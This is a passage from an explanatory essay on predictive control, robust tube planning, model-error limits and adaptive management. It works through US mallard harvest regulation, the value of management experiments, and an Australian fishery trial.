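| 1 | 0.661 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.448 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.407 | 0.001 |

Each forecast removes about five-sixths of the remaining excess because feedback shrinks x quickly. Under the best policy without forecasts, x keeps only about 41% of its value from one step to the next, so preparing now for a disturbance five steps away gains little.

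Yu and colleagues show that, in a task of T steps, a planner needs forecasts of only about the next log T steps to keep its total regret below a constant. This holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances from a bounded set, and even for plain receding-horizon control, which does not try to guess what comes after the last forecast. For some systems, no method can achieve this with substantially fewer forecasts.

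Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, extend the result to systems and costs that change over time. Their proof relies on the fact that an event's influence on the best current action falls exponentially with the number of steps between them. They assume the planner can steer the system from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps.

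Both papers assume exact forecasts and no limits on the state or the action, so they don't apply to the trap, where a limit made a step far in the future decisive. The limit on u matters as much as the limit on x. If braking were unlimited, the planner could return from 10 to 5 in one step, and looking one step ahead would be safe.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022) allow for forecast errors in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*. The effect of a forecast error shrinks exponentially the further ahead the error lies, so errors about the near future matter most. This helps a replanner, since distant forecasts are usually the least accurate. Errors about the system itself are more dangerous than errors about the disturbances. If the predicted effects of actions are inaccurate enough, the planner cannot stabilize the system.

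The 2022 paper also covers nonlinear systems with constraints, under stricter conditions. The forecast errors must be small, and each plan's target end state must be close to the one a planner with perfect foresight would choose. In practice, the planner usually doesn't know that state. The result bounds only the cost. Lin and colleagues leave open whether an acceptable plan will exist at every step, so a terminal condition or something similar is still necessary.

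Two papers from 2026 study planners that learn how the system behaves. The planner in *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (Pai, Shang and colleagues, 2026) works directly from recordings of the system's past behavior, without first fitting a model. It must follow a moving target whose path is known only a few steps ahead. Regret again shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows, and a long enough horizon keeps the system stable without a specially designed terminal cost. The analysis assumes that the system becomes exactly linear when the right extra variables are added, such as the square of an existing one. Few real systems are likely to satisfy this exactly, and the analysis doesn't include limits on the state or the action.

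In *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the planner chooses among several predictors as it learns. The bound on its regret combines a predictor's errors over the horizon with a term that grows with the square root of the running time. The second term becomes negligible per step, but the first does so only if the predictions become accurate, and a longer horizon cannot substitute for that accuracy.

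### The turnpike property

Long plans often quickly move close to the best resting state, spend most of their length there and leave it near the end. Economists named this the turnpike property, after the way drivers on a long trip join a fast road and turn off only near their destination.

Grüne illustrates this with the system x(next) = 2x + u, where x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 and the planner minimizes u². The steady state with the smallest u² is x = 0. Each plan starts by moving x toward zero but lets it drift to its upper limit at the end, for the same reason that x grew at the end of the earlier two-step plans. The planner never carries out that ending, and with a horizon of only 5 the actual x settles near zero. The remaining distance from zero shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows.

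This is why short plans with absurd endings can produce sensible behavior, and why a reviewer shouldn't reject a plan for its last few steps alone. But the trap has the turnpike property too. The best 30-step plan from x = 4 goes to 5.025, stays close to 5 for many steps and climbs to 10 at the end. The best resting state, 5, is also the point of no return, so being slightly above it is fatal. The turnpike property brings the planner close to the best resting state, which is enough only when small errors in every direction are safe.

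### Certifying a band of states

A planner that holds x at exactly 5 has no such room. If a disturbance pushes x up, full braking can't bring it back. The proof of recursive feasibility also no longer holds, because it relies on the system arriving exactly at the predicted x(1).

Suppose that disturbances can be as large as 0.2 in either direction. From x = 4, full braking gives 3.8, and the worst disturbance brings x back to 4. The planner can therefore keep x between −4 and 4 forever, for example with the policy u = −0.25x, which never needs an action larger than 1. From any x above 4, a long enough run of upward disturbances would push x beyond the planner's control. The disturbances therefore lower the safe limit from 5 to 4, which is the starting state of the trap.

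Tube MPC, the method behind the "tubes" described earlier, builds this margin into every plan. If z is the central path, planned as if there were no disturbances, v is its action at each step and −1.2(x − z) is the fixed correction, the actual action is

u = v − 1.2(x − z),

and the next departure from the path is simply the next disturbance. The real x then always stays within 0.2 of z.

The planner must leave room for the departures and the corrections. Corrections can use up to 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 of the available action, so v must stay between −0.76 and 0.76. To keep x below 10, z must stay at or below 9.8. The highest z the planner can hold with v = −0.76 is 3.8. At that z, the real x moves between 3.6 and 4, and the real action between −1 and −0.52.

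The shifted plan works again once the planner applies it to z. The central path has no disturbances, so the planner can drop the plan's first action and append a safe one as before. The planner has certified that the real state, x, will stay in the band around that path under every sequence of disturbances up to 0.2. The guarantee doesn't specify which path x will take, so a reviewer who approves the band has no reason to object when x moves around inside it.

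### When the model or the bound is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the disturbances stay within the assumed bound. If they can reach 0.3, x may reach 4.1 while the planner is holding z at 3.8. The correction would then require an action of −1.12, which isn't available. Seven upward disturbances of 0.3 in a row carry x from 3.8 past 5, as does a single shock of 1.3. Normally distributed disturbances have no bound, so no band is certain to contain x, and the planner can ensure only that x will probably stay inside for a given time.

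An error in the model can do the same damage. In the first comparison of a plan with a policy, assuming a growth factor of 1.2 when the true one was 1.3 hardly mattered, because the correction could be as strong as needed. With u limited to 1, the point of no return under a factor of 1.3 is 1/0.3, or 3.33. A planner that holds x near 3.8 is already past that point, even though it has certified such states as safe.

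The planner can protect itself by allowing for more, but it then has to operate further from the limit:

| What the planner allows for | Highest x it can hold |
|---|---|
| Exact model, no disturbance | 5 |
| Disturbances up to 0.2 | 4 |
| Growth factor up to 1.3 | 3.33 |
| Both | 2.67 |

A planner that uses a learned model needs an estimate of how wrong the model can be. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) treats the model's error as a disturbance and converts a bound on that error into a ball containing every possible disturbance, which a tube planner can use as usual. The ball is larger when the control input can be larger, so a planner that can act more strongly has to leave a wider margin. The result is proven, but only over the operating range where the error bound is valid. Another 2026 paper, *Region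 of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, applies the tube method to a two-wheeled balancing machine and assumes that disturbances to the motor voltage never exceed 0.075 volts, which a push from a passer-by could easily violate.

Anyone with the measurements can test the assumption at every step by comparing the new x with 1.2x + u from the step before. If the difference exceeds 0.2, either the model or the disturbance bound is wrong. This test may reveal the error only just in time. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.3, there are no disturbances, and the tube planner starts at x = 1 and heads for 3.8 as fast as its plan allows. The first difference is 0.1, which is within the bound. The second is 0.206, which exceeds it, but x has by then reached 3.318, just below the point of no return at 3.33. If the planner brakes fully at this point, x begins to fall, though very slowly.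 If it continues with its plan, x is 4.13 one step later, and no action can bring it back.

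## Updating the model each year: duck hunting in North America

A planner can detect that its growth factor is wrong by comparing each measurement with its prediction. Adaptive management adds a way to find a better growth factor.

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues described the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Governments usually assessed a project once, before approving it. Holling's group argued that assessment should continue while the project runs, because even careful assessors fail to predict some of what ecosystems do. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who had worked with Holling, developed the mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Several plausible models of a fish stock may imply different catches. Walters treated the choice of catch as a decision made without knowing which model is right, and asked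 when managers should deliberately vary the catch to learn.

The regulation of duck hunting in the United States is probably the most complete working example of adaptive management. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, the federal agency that sets limits on hunting migratory birds, adopted the approach in 1995 and publishes its models, data and calculations.

### Four uncertainties and four components

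The agency sets limits for four flyways, which are regions that roughly follow the birds' migration routes, and states choose their hunting seasons within those limits. In the Mississippi and Central Flyways, the general duck limits depend only on mallards that breed in the middle of the continent.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), its report for the 2025 season, lists the same four kinds of uncertainty as Williams. Environmental variation comes largely from changes in water, since ducks breed more successfully when the prairies have more ponds. Control is partial because the agency sets the season length and daily limit, but weather, migration timing and hunters' effort also affect how many ducks die. Observation is partial too, since the 2024 estimate of 6.61 million mallards had a standard error of 0.25 million, and the true number could easily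 have been 6.3 or 6.9 million.

The structural uncertainty is whether hunting deaths add to other deaths or replace them, which biologists have long debated. Suppose 30 of every 100 ducks would die in a year without hunting, and hunters shoot 10 in the autumn. If the remaining 90 face the same risks as before, 27 of them die and 63 survive. But if having fewer ducks leaves more food and space for the rest, natural deaths may fall enough that 70 survive, as many as without hunting. Biologists call hunting deaths additive in the first case and compensatory in the second. The more compensatory they are, the less a long season reduces the population.

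The program consists of a short list of possible seasons, a set of population models, a weight for each model and an objective. The table lists the possible seasons for the Mississippi Flyway and the share of adult male mid-continent mallards that the agency expects hunters to kill under each.

| Option | Days | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
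| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 11.1% |

The share is above zero in a closed season because Canadians would still hunt.

The objective is to maximize total long-run harvest, which requires keeping the population healthy. Since 2003, the agency has also agreed not to close the season when mallards are above a threshold, originally 5.5 million. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaskan mallards as part of the stock and had to lower the threshold. Subtracting them gave 5.25 million, but in simulations this made closed seasons 70% more frequent. The agency chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected performance about the same. Setting the threshold is therefore partly a decision about how often to close the season.

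### Updating the weights

Each spring, crews count ducks and ponds from the air, and on the prairies ground crews recount some of the same strips to estimate how many birds the air crews missed. Hunters report numbered leg bands from the ducks they shoot, which helps the agency estimate what share of the population hunters killed. In the program's original design, each model used this information to predict the next spring's count. When that count arrived, the agency raised the weights of the models that had predicted it well and lowered the weights of the others.

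Bayes' rule gives the new weights. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the old weights, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the likelihoods that the models gave to the observed count, then

new weight of model i = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …).

For example, suppose 7.2 million mallards would be alive next spring without hunting, and hunters take 11%. A fully additive model predicts 7.2 × 0.89, or 6.4 million, while a fully compensatory one still predicts 7.2 million. Weather and survey errors give both predictions a standard deviation of 0.5 million. The models start with equal weights, and the survey finds 6.6 million.

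| | Additive model | Compensatory model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted count, millions | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Size of the miss, in standard deviations (z) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Relative likelihood, e^(−z²/2) | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Old weight | 50% | 50% |
| New weight | 65% | 35% |

If the following year's count supports the additive model just as strongly, its weight rises to 78%. In the meantime, managers can choose a season without settling on one model. They choose the season that does best on average across the models, counting each according to its weight.

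The weights always add up to 100%, however, so they rank the models without showing whether any of them is good. If the survey had found 5.4 million mallards, the additive model's weight would have jumped to 99%, even though its prediction would have been a million too high. Reweighting also can't remove an error that every model shares, and the mallard models may have had such errors. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005), the agency revised them extensively in 2002 because estimates of survival and reproduction appeared to be too high.

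Learning can also stall when the hunting seasons don't change. If hunters take 11% of mallards every year, an additive model with 8.1 million mallards in the absence of hunting predicts 7.2 million, the same as the compensatory model. The two models then make the same prediction every year, so surveys can't tell them apart unless the share killed changes.

### From several models to one

For mid-continent mallards, the agency replaced its set of models in 2020 with a single integrated population model, which combines counts, banding data and other records. One number in the model describes how strongly hunting deaths reduce survival, and another describes how much crowding reduces breeding. Each year the agency uses Bayesian methods to re-estimate these numbers and their uncertainty.

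This represents the argument about hunting better, since the truth may lie between the two extremes. But updating the model can only distinguish among possibilities that its equations include. If ducks respond to hunting in some other way, the updated estimates will fit the data as closely as the equations allow but may still predict badly under a new kind of season.

The western mallard models use one number to scale the effect of the harvest, with a median estimate of 1.29 in Alaska and 0.57 farther south. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service warns that this number doesn't represent any particular biological mechanism and should be interpreted cautiously. Updating it each year may improve the forecasts without explaining why the two populations differ.

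A new model can also change what the agency allows. For the 2025 season, the agency adopted a new model for the northern pintail, another duck, and an interim policy that set a daily limit of three birds. The Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* records that state biologists from the Mississippi Flyway were concerned about introducing a three-bird limit when pintails were near a record low. They also wanted outside experts to review the model before anyone approved a policy based on it.

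The 2026 survey, the first after a season with the new limit, found 2.0 million pintails, compared with 2.2 million in 2025. The difference is within the survey's margin of error, and one season is too short to show whether the new model is better.

### The policy as a table

To turn its models into a policy, the agency uses stochastic dynamic programming, which works backward from the future. Let s be the state: the number of mallards, the number of ponds and the previous season's option. Let a be the option chosen, H the resulting harvest and s′ the state a year later. The largest total harvest that managers can expect over n years is then

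Vₙ(s) = max over a of E[H(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)], with V₀ = 0,

where E is the average over the weather, hunters' success and the other uncertainties.

With one year left, the liberal option is always best, because the objective doesn't value ducks left alive at the end. With two years left, a duck that survives the first season may breed and add to the second harvest, so a shorter first season can be better. The computer keeps adding earlier years until the best option in every state stops changing. The agency's forecasts run for about 100 years, so the liberal final season has practically no effect on the present one. The strange endings of long plans in the turnpike examples were harmless for the same reason.

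Unlike most receding-horizon controllers, the duck program has few enough options and state variables to solve for every state in advance and publish the whole policy. This is part of the table for the 2025 season, which applies if the previous season was liberal:

| Mallards, millions | 3 million ponds | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds | 7 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
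| 4.0 | closed | closed | closed | restrictive | restrictive |
| 4.25 | closed | closed | restrictive | restrictive | moderate |
| 4.5 | closed | restrictive | restrictive | restrictive | liberal |
| 4.75 | restrictive | restrictive | restrictive | moderate | liberal |
| 5.0 | restrictive | restrictive | moderate | liberal | liberal |
| 5.25 | restrictive | moderate | liberal | liberal | liberal |
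| 5.5 | restrictive | moderate | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| 5.75 | moderate | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| 6.0 or more | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal |

The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the policy table prescribed a liberal season for 2025. Anyone can check this by finding the cell for those two values. It is much harder to check whether the table is right, because that depends on the model, the objective and a calculation over many simulated years.

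Small errors in the duck count matter near the boundaries between policies. With 5 million ponds, the policy goes from restrictive to liberal as the duck count rises from 4.75 to 5.25 million. That range is one standard error on either side of 5 million ducks, if the survey is as accurate as in 2024. At a count of 6.61 million ducks, the same error would not change the policy.

The agency explains that closures in the table reflect its objective and the available options, and aren't necessarily required to protect the population in the long term. With only four options, skipping a harvest entirely may be the best way to increase later ones.

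### Almost three decades of liberal seasons

The policy for mid-continent mallards has called for a liberal season every year since 1998. In 2007, for instance, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service counted 9.05 million of these mallards, far above any number at which the 2025 table would restrict hunting. The agency therefore has harvest estimates from 26 liberal seasons (1998 to 2023) but no experience with the moderate or restrictive options in their current form.

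The agency predicts the harvest under those options by adjusting its original estimates in proportion to what happened in liberal seasons. If hunters in liberal seasons killed 10% fewer mallards than predicted, the agency assumes they would also kill 10% fewer than predicted in moderate seasons. The relative differences between the options therefore still come entirely from the original estimates.

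In 2002 the agency allowed liberal and moderate seasons to start about a week earlier and end about a week later. An earlier analysis suggested that this would add about 2 percentage points to the share of mid-continent mallards killed. By 2007 the estimate had fallen to 0.9 points, and with data through 2023 it was 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The program learned that the change mattered much less than expected, and it could learn this only by letting hunters use the longer dates. The agency still cautions that a reliable estimate would require a controlled experiment.

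Some evidence also suggests that the options have less effect than the agency assumes. The agency compared estimated harvest rates in California and Oregon from 1990–1995, when seasons were mostly more restrictive, with those from 2002–2007, when seasons were liberal, and found no apparent relationship between the rates and the rules. However, the methods for estimating harvest rates also changed between the periods, so the comparison can't show whether shorter seasons reduce the harvest.

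To make such estimates possible, the agency tries to keep the options the same for many years. Frequent changes would leave it with little data on any one set. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), a regulation published in August, fixed the options for general duck seasons for periods of at least five years.

Until 2026, the agency had to write new regulations every year, and from 2018 to 2025 it published the final ones on average only seven days before hunting began. The new regulation sets the procedure for choosing hunting limits, while a memorandum sets the limits themselves. The first memorandum covers three seasons, from 2026–27 to 2028–29. The agency still makes a decision every year and must update the memorandum early if its policies require a change.

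Every commenter except two opponents of hunting objected to the three-year cycle, partly because the agency hadn't coordinated it with the states. The agency kept the cycle and replied that annual decisions would continue. It added that since 1995, neither it nor the flyway councils, which represent the states, had recommended departing from the policy for general duck seasons. That record is impressive, but the policy is easy to follow when it gives hunters the longest available season every year.

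### Old surveys, missing surveys and fewer pilots

The agency originally used each spring's survey to set the season that autumn. Under a reform it adopted in 2013, it now sets each season the autumn before. The May 2026 survey therefore informs the season that begins in autumn 2027. By then, the ducks will have gone through another hunting season and another breeding season. State governments get more time to plan, but managers have to act on older information.

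Because of this delay, managers need to know how heavily hunters will have harvested the ducks since the last count. The agency adjusted its calculations to account for this, so the table depends on the previous season's option. The agency's simulations suggested that the reform would not greatly reduce the program's performance, but they could not show what to do when conditions change sharply after the decision.

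That problem arose almost immediately after the COVID-19 pandemic led the agency to cancel the main breeding survey in 2020 and 2021. Without new counts to test its models' predictions, the agency used the models themselves to estimate how many ducks there were. It could still use some other data, including harvest records, but it couldn't detect a model's errors by checking the model against its own estimates.

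There was also a drought in 2021. Biologists in the Mississippi Flyway doubted that a liberal season was appropriate for 2022–23. According to the Harvest Management Working Group's 2023 report, they complained that the process for changing a season after the decision was unclear. The 2013 reform allowed changes in extreme situations, but nobody had defined what counted as extreme. Agency staff had indicated that they could close the season but not shorten it.

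Money is another constraint. *Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) reports that the agency stopped surveying three areas in eastern Canada in 2011 because it had fewer aviation staff. No current policy uses data from those areas. By 2023, however, the agency had asked the states to comment on wider cuts to monitoring. The Central Flyway's representatives said that budgets had been flat for more than ten years, which means they had fallen after inflation. The Mississippi Flyway's representatives expected every proposed cut to harm ducks, hunters or both.

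An estimate's standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of survey strips, so flying half as many strips would raise the error for mid-continent mallards from 0.25 million to about 0.35 million. This might not change this year's decision, since a large population gets a liberal season anyway. But the agency would learn more slowly, and its count would be less accurate when the mallard population was close to a boundary between season types.

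### When the system itself changes

Annual updating works best if what managers are trying to learn about doesn't change. If drought, farming or a warmer climate changes how many ducklings a pond can support, older data become less relevant, and the model may fit past conditions better than current ones.

The agency can adjust its estimates as new data arrive, but it then calculates the policy as if the updated relationships will last for about a century. At the 2023 meeting, the Atlantic Flyway's representatives called this unrealistic. They doubted the forecasts even 30 years ahead and said of environmental change that "we seem to be chasing that change". One session was on reconsidering duck management and included a talk by Scott Boomer, the working group's coordinator, and Fred Johnson, titled "An emerging crisis for AHM" (adaptive harvest management).

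The Atlantic representatives suggested giving less weight to harvests in the distant future. If each year's harvest counts for 5% less than the previous year's, a duck shot in 30 years counts for about a fifth as much as one shot now, and a duck shot in 100 years counts for almost nothing. This makes errors in distant forecasts matter less, but it also makes it more attractive to shoot ducks now instead of leaving them to breed. Forecasting how the environment will change would avoid this problem, but managers would need to know the direction and speed of the change.

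Recent mallard counts have been low. According to the 2024 report, mid-continent mallards would average 7.79 million if managers followed the policy and the model was correct. That year's count was 6.61 million. One low count, or several during a drought, doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the average includes wet and dry years. But if dry years become more common, that average will be too high, and the policy may allow too much hunting.

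Dooley and colleagues put the 2026 count at 5.9 million mallards in the main survey area, 11% fewer than in 2025 and 26% below the long-term average. The number of ponds rose 14% to 4.8 million, still 9% below average. Murphey (2026) notes in *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, an article for the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, that the mallard count was the lowest since 1993. The group's scientists mainly blamed several years of drought.

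Unlike the area in the policy table, the main survey area includes Alaska and excludes three Great Lakes states, though both had about 6.6 million mallards in 2024. With 4.75 million ponds, the 2025 table prescribes a liberal season for 5.5 million or more mallards, so a count of 5.9 million would still qualify. The agency recalculates the table each year, but Murphey also expected it to recommend liberal seasons in every flyway for 2027–28.

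Another fall of 11% would reduce the population from 5.9 million to about 5.25 million. At that size, with 4.75 million ponds, the 2025 table gives a moderate season. The agency may therefore soon have to use the present form of the moderate season, whose effects it has never measured, while the population is unusually low.

### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

A simple alternative would be to allow a liberal season whenever there are at least 6 million mid-continent mallards. Estimates of this population stayed between 6.2 and 11.9 million from 1992 to 2024, so this rule would have produced the same liberal seasons as the program did from 1998 onward, without model weights or dynamic programming. The decisions alone provide no evidence that the more complicated method led to better decisions than the simple rule would have.

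The number of ducks is also not enough to tell whether the program works. Mallards were plentiful for much of its history and are now scarce, but rainfall changed as well, and there is no similar population managed under a different rule for comparison. Scientists at Ducks Unlimited argue that habitat, particularly water on the prairies, affects annual changes in duck numbers far more than hunting does at present levels. If they are right, even an excellent rule for setting seasons can improve the population only a little. Their claim is hard to test because seasons have been liberal for so long that there are few recent years of lighter hunting to compare.

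The agency's simulations offer some indirect evidence that a simpler rule might perform almost as well as the current one. If managers can decide a year earlier with little expected loss, the program probably doesn't depend on very precise adjustments. But the simulations use the program's own models, so they repeat any mistakes in them. A more convincing comparison would test both rules in many simulated worlds, including some in which those models are wrong.

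The program's clearest benefit may be that it settled how to make decisions. The agency says that disagreement about the biology makes decisions more contentious, but under the program, people who disagree about how hunting deaths affect the duck population can still agree on the options, the objective and how to weigh new evidence. A simple threshold could provide some of that agreement, but someone would still have to choose the number. The population model gives a reason to choose one threshold over another and to change it when the evidence changes. Whether that is worth the cost depends mostly on what happens below 6 million mallards, where the program and a simple threshold could lead to different hunting seasons.

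## Managing in order to learn

Because the agency has chosen liberal duck seasons for almost three decades, it has little data on its other options. Any planner that always does what its current model recommends can get stuck this way. Even if it measures and replans at every step, its actions may never produce a measurement that conflicts with the model.

### A wrong model that fits the data

Suppose the planner of the example system is unsure how fast x grows and how strongly its own actions work. The system is now

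x(next) = ax + bu + w,

and the planner believes that a is 1.2 and b is 1, as before. With stage cost x² + u² and no limits on u, the best policy for those values is u = −0.79x. The planner then expects x to keep about 41% of its value from one step to the next, because 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41.

In fact, a is 0.803 and b is only 0.5. But 0.803 − 0.5 × 0.79 is also 0.41, so the behavior of x and the average cost of 1.95 per step both match the planner's predictions. The best policy for the real system is u = −0.5x, with an average cost of 1.80. Replanning does not reveal this, so the planner's average cost stays about 8% higher than necessary for as long as it runs.

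The planner can't detect the mistake from its measurements because u is always the same multiple of x. It can estimate only the combined effect, a − 0.79b, and many pairs of values for a and b give the same result. To separate the two, it has to do something that is pointless according to its model, such as adding a small random nudge to each action. With nudges of standard deviation 0.5, it can estimate b after 64 steps with a standard error of 0.25, which puts 0.5 and 1 two standard errors apart. The nudges add about 0.37 to the cost of each step, or 24 in total. The better policy then saves 0.15 a step, so recovering the added cost takes about 160 further steps. If b had turned out to be 1 after all, the nudges would have added 47 to the total cost and saved nothing.

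### Passive and active learning

In passive adaptive management, managers update their models as data arrive but choose each action only for its expected direct result. In active adaptive management, they also consider what they will learn from it. Sainsbury (1991) points out in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* that the passive approach relies on mistakes or outside events to supply the variation needed for learning. The two world wars supplied such variation in the North Sea by keeping fishing boats in port, and scientists learned from the first that overfishing was real.

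Engineers call the active version dual control, a term from a 1960 paper by the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum. Under dual control, an action is used both to steer the system and to learn about it. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2018) notes that Walters described adaptive management as a dual control problem in his 1986 book.

In some problems, the choice of action doesn't affect how much the planner learns. The economists Herbert Simon, in 1956, and Henri Theil, in 1957, showed that a planner can sometimes replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value and still choose the best action. This property, called certainty equivalence, holds if the system is linear with known coefficients, the cost is quadratic, the disturbances add to the state and don't depend on the actions, and there are no limits on the state x or the action u. If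 the measurements are also linear, with errors that don't depend on the actions, the planner can estimate the state first and then choose the action as though the estimate were exact, and its choice doesn't affect the accuracy of the next estimate.

The conditions for certainty equivalence do not hold when b is unknown, because b multiplies u and a large action therefore reveals more about b than a small one. Sainsbury argues that fisheries managers usually act as if certainty equivalence held anyway. Scientists discuss the uncertainty at length but then select one best model, and managers apply its advice to the whole fishery as though the model were true.

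### What a trial is worth

Consider a manager who chooses between two actions each year. The safe action yields 5 and provides no information. The trial action yields 9 under one model and 0 under another, equally likely model, and one year of it reveals which model is true.

Over a single year, the safe action has an expected return of 5 and the trial has 4.5, so a manager who replans every year with a one-year horizon will choose the safe action every time. A longer horizon doesn't help if the plan is a fixed list of actions, because each trial year in the list lowers the expected total by 0.5.

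The trial becomes the better choice once the manager plans a response to each result. If the first year yields 9, they continue with the trial action, and if it yields 0, they return to the safe one. The nine remaining years then yield an average of 7 each, so the expected total is 4.5 + 9 × 7 = 67.5, compared with 50 for ten safe years.

If the manager knew from the start which model was true, the expected total would be 10 × 7 = 70. The best total without learning is 50, and the difference of 20 is the expected value of perfect information. No study is worth more than that. The trial gains 17.5 of the 20. But information has value only if it could change the manager's action. If the trial action yielded either 9 or 6, the manager would choose it under both models, so learning which one was true would be worth nothing.

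The trial's gains soon outweigh its losses in this example because success is worth so much. The next table shows the results when a successful trial yields less. The last column gives the annual discount at which the trial would not be worthwhile even if the program never ended.

| Yield if the trial succeeds | Expected loss in the first year | Expected gain in each later year | Shortest program in which the trial wins | Discount that rules it out |
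|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 years | 80% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 years | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 years | 20% |

In the bottom row, a manager who expects to change jobs in five years has no personal reason to experiment, even if the fishery will last for centuries. *Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2013) lists this kind of short-sightedness among the reasons managers rarely learn by experiment.

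One trial seldom settles the matter as neatly as it does here. To decide when to experiment in general, a planner can treat its own beliefs as part of the state. If p stands for the current probabilities of the models, the equation for duck seasons becomes

Vₙ(s, p) = max over a of E[H(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′, p′)],

where p′ stands for the probabilities after the next measurement. A passive planner leaves p unchanged while it plans and updates it only after acting. An active planner may accept a smaller harvest H now because a better-informed p′ will improve later choices.

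McCarthy and Possingham (2007), in *Active adaptive management for conservation*, used this method for problems such as choosing between two ways of replanting a site, where each attempt either succeeds or fails. The best choice depended partly on how much the managers already knew and how many years they had left. In a simple example, an old method works 60% of the time, a new one is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 100%, and the manager plants one plot a year.

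The new method's expected success rate is 50%, below the old method's 60%, so a passive manager never tries it. With three years left, an active manager doesn't try it either, because starting with the new method gives 1.78 expected successes and staying with the old one gives 1.80. With four years left, starting with the new method is better, by 2.43 to 2.40. If the first plot fails, the best policy is to return to the old method for good, even though there is still a 16% chance that the new one is better.

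Williams's *Passive and active adaptive management* compares the two approaches at a wildlife refuge where managers decide when to lower the water in the impoundments. A passive manager would lower it only when that looked better under the current models. An active manager might also lower it in a year when leaving it alone looked slightly better, in order to learn from the result. Williams stresses the trade-off between the cost of running an active program and its long-term benefits.

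### Closing part of the North West Shelf

Sainsbury calculated the value of an experiment for a fishery on the continental shelf of northwestern Australia. Taiwanese trawlers had worked there since 1972 and trawled the most in 1974, for about 80,000 hours. In the early 1960s, emperors and snappers made up 40–60% of the fish by weight in research catches. By 1983 they made up about 10%, while threadfin bream and lizardfish had risen from about 10% to 25%. The nets had also removed many of the sponges and other large animals that grow on the seabed.

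Australian fishers had begun trapping emperors and snappers in 1984 and wanted more of them. Whether the fish would return depended on why they had declined. Sainsbury fitted two versions of each of four explanations to the historical data and gave all eight the same probability.

| Explanation | Probability in 1985 | Best long-term use, if trapping can expand |
|---|---|---|
| Each group of fish is limited only by its own numbers | 25% | Light trapping |
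| Emperors and snappers hold down bream and lizardfish | 25% | Light trapping |
| Bream and lizardfish hold down emperors and snappers | 25% | Light trapping |
| Trawling destroys the habitat that emperors and snappers need | 25% | Heavy trapping |

Some evidence already supported the habitat explanation. In photographs from 1983, emperors appeared in 2.1% of the frames that showed large seabed animals and in 0.3% of the others. But the photographs didn't show how quickly the habitat would grow back, or how many fish would return with it.

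The habitat explanation called for a fishing rate three times as high as the other three explanations did. Those three called for the same decision, so distinguishing among them had no value for management. Heavy trapping would become the better choice if the probability of the habitat explanation rose from 25% to about 33%, so the experiment didn't have to prove that explanation beyond doubt.

Sainsbury then simulated the surveys that managers might see under each explanation, updated the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and calculated the income from the choices that would follow. The trial had two years without fishing and three years of trapping, with a survey costing A$0.3 million every year. Because the region is remote, he gave the trap fishery only an even chance of being able to expand. He discounted future income by 5% a year.

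| Strategy | Expected value, A$ million |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Keep trawling for ten years with surveys, then choose | 29.7 |
| Switch at once to light trapping, the best guess | 35.4 |
| Five-year trial on the whole shelf, then choose | 37.4 |
| Five-year trial on half the shelf, then choose | 40.6 |
| Perfect information from the start | 45.8 |

Ten years of careful monitoring under continued trawling was worth less than acting immediately on the best guess, because surveys of a trawled seabed couldn't show what would happen without trawling. The trial on half the shelf gained 5.2 over the best guess, half of what perfect information could have added, and trawlers kept paying licence fees for the other half of the shelf.

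The state government saw merit in the proposal, but the federal government was at first content to leave things as they were. The two governments eventually closed one area to foreign trawlers in October 1985 and a second in October 1987, which left three zones with different histories. Sainsbury says the analysis strongly influenced these closures, although the governments never formally adopted adaptive management and also had other reasons for them.

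Fish became more abundant in the closed areas. Then, in 1988, Australian trawlers began working there, which was not anticipated in the analysis. Trawling also changed in the open areas. FRDC, Australia's fisheries research funder, reports that foreign trawlers gradually lost access to the shelf from 1986 and were gone after 1990.

*Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 1997 analysis found increases in both the seabed animals and the fish associated with them, which supported the habitat explanation. An increase in fish alone would have been weaker evidence, because under any of the four explanations fish can recover when people catch fewer of them.

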